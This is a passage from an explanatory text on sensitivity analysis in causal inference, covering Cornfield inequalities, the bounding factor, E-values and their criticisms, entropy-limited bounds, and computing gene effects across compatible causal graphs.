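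RR = [r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p₁] / [r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p₀]

Without the r₀ at the start of the top and bottom, this fraction would be p₁/p₀, which is above 1 because smokers have the higher risk. Adding the same positive amount to the top and bottom of such a fraction brings it closer to 1. Therefore

RR ≤ p₁/p₀.

The top is also at most r₁ and the bottom at least r₀, so

RR ≤ r₁/r₀.

The genotype would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiply the risk of cancer by at least 10.73. Even if every smoker carried it, at most 9.3% of non-smokers could. Cornfield and colleagues gave the first inequality, and Schlesselman later added the second.

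Even a genotype that meets both conditions may be too weak. Write s for p₁/p₀ and c for r₁/r₀. The risk ratio becomes

RR = [1 + (c − 1)p₁] / [1 + (c − 1)p₁/s]

This grows with p₁, so it is largest when every smoker carries the genotype. Setting p₁ = 1 gives

RR ≤ sc / (s + c − 1).

When s and c are both 10.73, the right-hand side is 5.63, so the genotype could account for about half of the observed ratio.

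Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, call this expression the bounding factor. They proved that it also works for any number of hidden causes with any number of levels, even if smoking has an effect of its own. Here s is the largest ratio by which any level of the hidden causes is more common among smokers than non-smokers, and c is the largest ratio of risks between any two levels within either group. The causal risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by the bounding factor.

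The analyst can now report a lower limit for each strength of confounding. The table sets s and c equal and compares smoking with a much weaker association.

| s and c | Lowest causal risk ratio if 10.73 is observed | Lowest causal risk ratio if 1.3 is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 10.73 | 1.30 |
| 1.5 | 9.54 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 8.05 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 3.86 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 0.25 |

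A hidden cause that doubles both ratios hardly matters for smoking, but it could explain the whole of the weaker association.

*The impossible confounder*, a study of COVID-19 vaccines, gives the requirement as s × c ≥ RR, which is true but much too weak. For smoking, ratios of 3.3 each might then seem to be enough, but together they can account for a risk ratio of only about 1.9.

### The E-value

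Sensitivity analysis asks how strong hidden confounding would have to be to change a conclusion. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a single number for this, the E-value. It is the strength at which s and c, if equal, could just explain away the association. Setting both to E gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

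For smoking, E is 10.73 + √(10.73 × 9.73) = 20.95. For a risk ratio of 1.3, it is 1.3 + √(1.3 × 0.3) = 1.92. If one of the two ratios is smaller than E, the other has to be larger. For a protective effect, with a risk ratio below 1, the analyst inverts the risk ratio before calculating E.

VanderWeele and Ding recommend a second E-value for the confidence limit closest to 1. The examples below are theirs, except for smoking.

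| Association | Risk ratio (end of interval nearest 1) | E-value | E-value for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | 10.73 (8.02) | 20.95 | 15.52 |
| Formula feeding and infant death from respiratory infection | 3.9 (1.8) | 7.26 | 3.0 |
| Breastfeeding and the mother's ovarian cancer | 0.5 (0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia | 0.80 (0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

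The leukaemia result has a smaller p-value than the ovarian cancer result (below 0.001, against 0.006), yet a much weaker hidden cause could explain it. More data make a p-value smaller when an association is real, but the E-value depends on how large the association is. A risk ratio of 1.3 has an E-value of 1.92 whether the dataset has a thousand rows or a million.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cornfield-type analysis works best for risk ratios and binary outcomes. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) proves a version of the original Cornfield inequalities for odds ratios.

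### Deciding whether an E-value is large

An E-value is only a threshold, whereas the estimates of ζ in the light-sensor experiment measure how much confounding there is. Somebody still has to judge whether a real hidden cause could reach that threshold, as Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge despite their title. Concluding that no confounder satisfies their inequality requires an assumption, even though showing that a confounder must satisfy it does not.

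As a rough guide, VanderWeele and Ding note that variables that double or triple a risk exist in medicine and the social sciences but are not very common, and that variables that do this for both the exposure and the outcome are rarer still. By that standard, a hidden confounder of strength 1.92 is plausible, but one of strength 20.95 is not. They set no cut-off, and suggest calculating how much the estimate would have changed if the analyst had left out the measured confounders.

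The smoking threshold also assumes the best case for Fisher. At 20.95, every smoker would have to carry the genotype, along with 4.8% of non-smokers. If only half of smokers carried it and s stayed at 20.95, the genotype would have to multiply the risk of cancer by about 41. Leppälä writes that the 1959 paper dealt Fisher's hypothesis "a deathblow", but the inequality could do this only because a genotype that powerful was so implausible.

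Without a standard for judging E-values, researchers can draw opposite conclusions from similar ones. VanderWeele and Ding considered the evidence on leukaemia fairly weak, because a confounder with ratios of 1.4 "does not seem implausible". *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia in advanced maternal age pregnant women* (2026) reports nearly the same E-values, 1.73 for the estimate and 1.46 for the confidence interval, but calls its result "moderately robust".

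### Criticisms and replies

*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) examined 87 articles that reported E-values. Only 34 named a specific missing confounder, and 33 gave no E-value for the confidence interval. The median E-value for the interval was 1.49 where researchers thought confounding unlikely to affect their results, and 1.28 where they thought it likely. In at least a quarter of the first group, this E-value was 1, so the interval was already consistent with no effect.

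VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people misuse the method and probably report E-values more often when they are large. They want researchers to report the E-value for the confidence interval, name likely confounders, and compare the E-value with known associations. They also note that 52 of 69 comparison articles without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding, which is worse than reporting an E-value.

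Another objection, from Ioannidis and colleagues, is that a high E-value may give false reassurance, because dozens of weak confounders can add up to a strong one. Greenland raised the opposite concern, that a low E-value may cause needless alarm, because adjusting for variables such as age and sex also removes much of the confounding from unmeasured variables related to them.

Comparing hidden causes with the E-value can make them seem weaker or stronger than they are. Suppose ten hidden causes are independent of one another among both the exposed and the unexposed, and each is 1.5 times as common among the exposed and multiplies the risk by 1.5. One such cause can produce a risk ratio of at most 1.125, so all ten together can produce at most 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2. They could therefore explain away a risk ratio of 3, even though its E-value is 5.4 and each cause has a strength of only 1.5.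 But if we treat the ten as one combined cause, s and c are both 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. That is far above the smoking threshold of 20.95, yet the ten causes could not explain the smoking association.

Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, found the same problem when they simulated a study of whether certain painkillers raise the risk of a psychiatric diagnosis, using data from 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They treated the 14 recorded background variables as the complete set of confounders, then calculated the risk ratio an analyst would observe without adjusting for them. The observed risk ratio was 1.24 and the true one was 1.15, so the bias was only 7%. But s was at least 9.93 and c was 261, while the E-value was 1.79. Even an analyst who knew s and c could have concluded only that the causal risk ratio was at least 0.13.

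VanderWeele and Mathur had already conceded part of this. They write that when there are several important unmeasured confounders, even a large E-value is little evidence of causation, and the data are probably unsuitable for the question. They recommend the method mainly when there is one known unmeasured confounder, or when the analyst has adjusted for every known confounder.

A remaining objection is that the E-value is just the risk ratio on another scale and uses no information about actual confounders. VanderWeele and Ding designed it that way, partly because critics of earlier methods said researchers could choose the strength of confounding to make their results look robust. This simplicity does little harm for an association as strong as that between smoking and lung cancer. For a risk ratio of 1.3, whether confounding could explain the association depends on which confounders are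 missing and how common they are, so an analyst who knows something about them should use that knowledge.

### Bounds for a simple hidden cause

Jiang and colleagues instead limit the hidden cause's entropy, which is measured in bits and is 0 for something that never varies and 1 for a fair coin. This entropy caps how strongly the hidden cause can link X to the way Y would respond to X. Adding this limit can narrow the assumption-free bounds, and the narrowed bounds approach the observed rate p(y | x) as the entropy approaches zero.

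The entropy limit narrows the bounds only if it is strict. Without it, Cheryl's migraine rate if she ate a banana every day would be between 17% and 91%. The limit must be below about 0.42 bits to raise the lower bound and below about 0.19 bits to lower the upper bound. Her potassium deficiency, present on 20% of days, has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so knowing that figure would not narrow either bound.

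An analyst who wrongly assumed that the hidden cause had at most 0.1 bits of entropy, the amount for a cause present on about 1.3% of days, would get a narrower range of 35% to 88%. That range excludes the true rate of 26%.

### One effect for each compatible graph

So far, the direction from X to Y was known and the problem was the hidden cause. Sometimes the analyst assumes there are no hidden confounders but does not know which way the arrows point. The analyst can then compute the effect under each graph that fits the data and report all of them.

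Suppose two genes and a plant's flowering time each have variance 1. The correlation between the genes is 0.8, and flowering time has a correlation of 0.4 with gene 1 and 0.5 with gene 2. Since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, gene 1 adds no information about flowering time once we know gene 2. If the system is linear, the data are faithful to the graph and flowering time does not affect the genes, two graphs are consistent with these correlations.

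| Graph | Effect of gene 1 on flowering | Effect of gene 2 on flowering |
|---|---|---|
| gene 1 → gene 2 → flowering | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| gene 1 ← gene 2 → flowering | 0 | 0.5 |

Gene 2 has an effect of 0.5 either way, while gene 1 could have none. A biologist who can run only one experiment should therefore test gene 2. With many genes there are too many graphs to list, but we can calculate a gene's effect from its direct causes alone, so we only need to go through the possible sets of direct causes.

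In 2012 Stekhoven and colleagues applied this idea to the flowering time of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant common in genetics. As Bühlmann (2020) describes in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, they used data on the activity of 21,326 genes in plants that nobody had intervened on to predict how flowering time would change if a single gene were knocked out. Bühlmann argues that such predictions need not be exact. If they are better than those from ordinary regression, they can help a laboratory choose which genes to knock out first, and the knock-outs then test the predictions.

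Gene deletions provided such a test in the yeast study, and IDA, the method that computes effects over all compatible graphs, did not clearly beat guessing. One possible reason is hidden confounding, which these ranges do not account for. If an unmeasured gene affected both gene 2 and flowering, the true effect of gene 2 could be zero even though both graphs in the table give 0.5.
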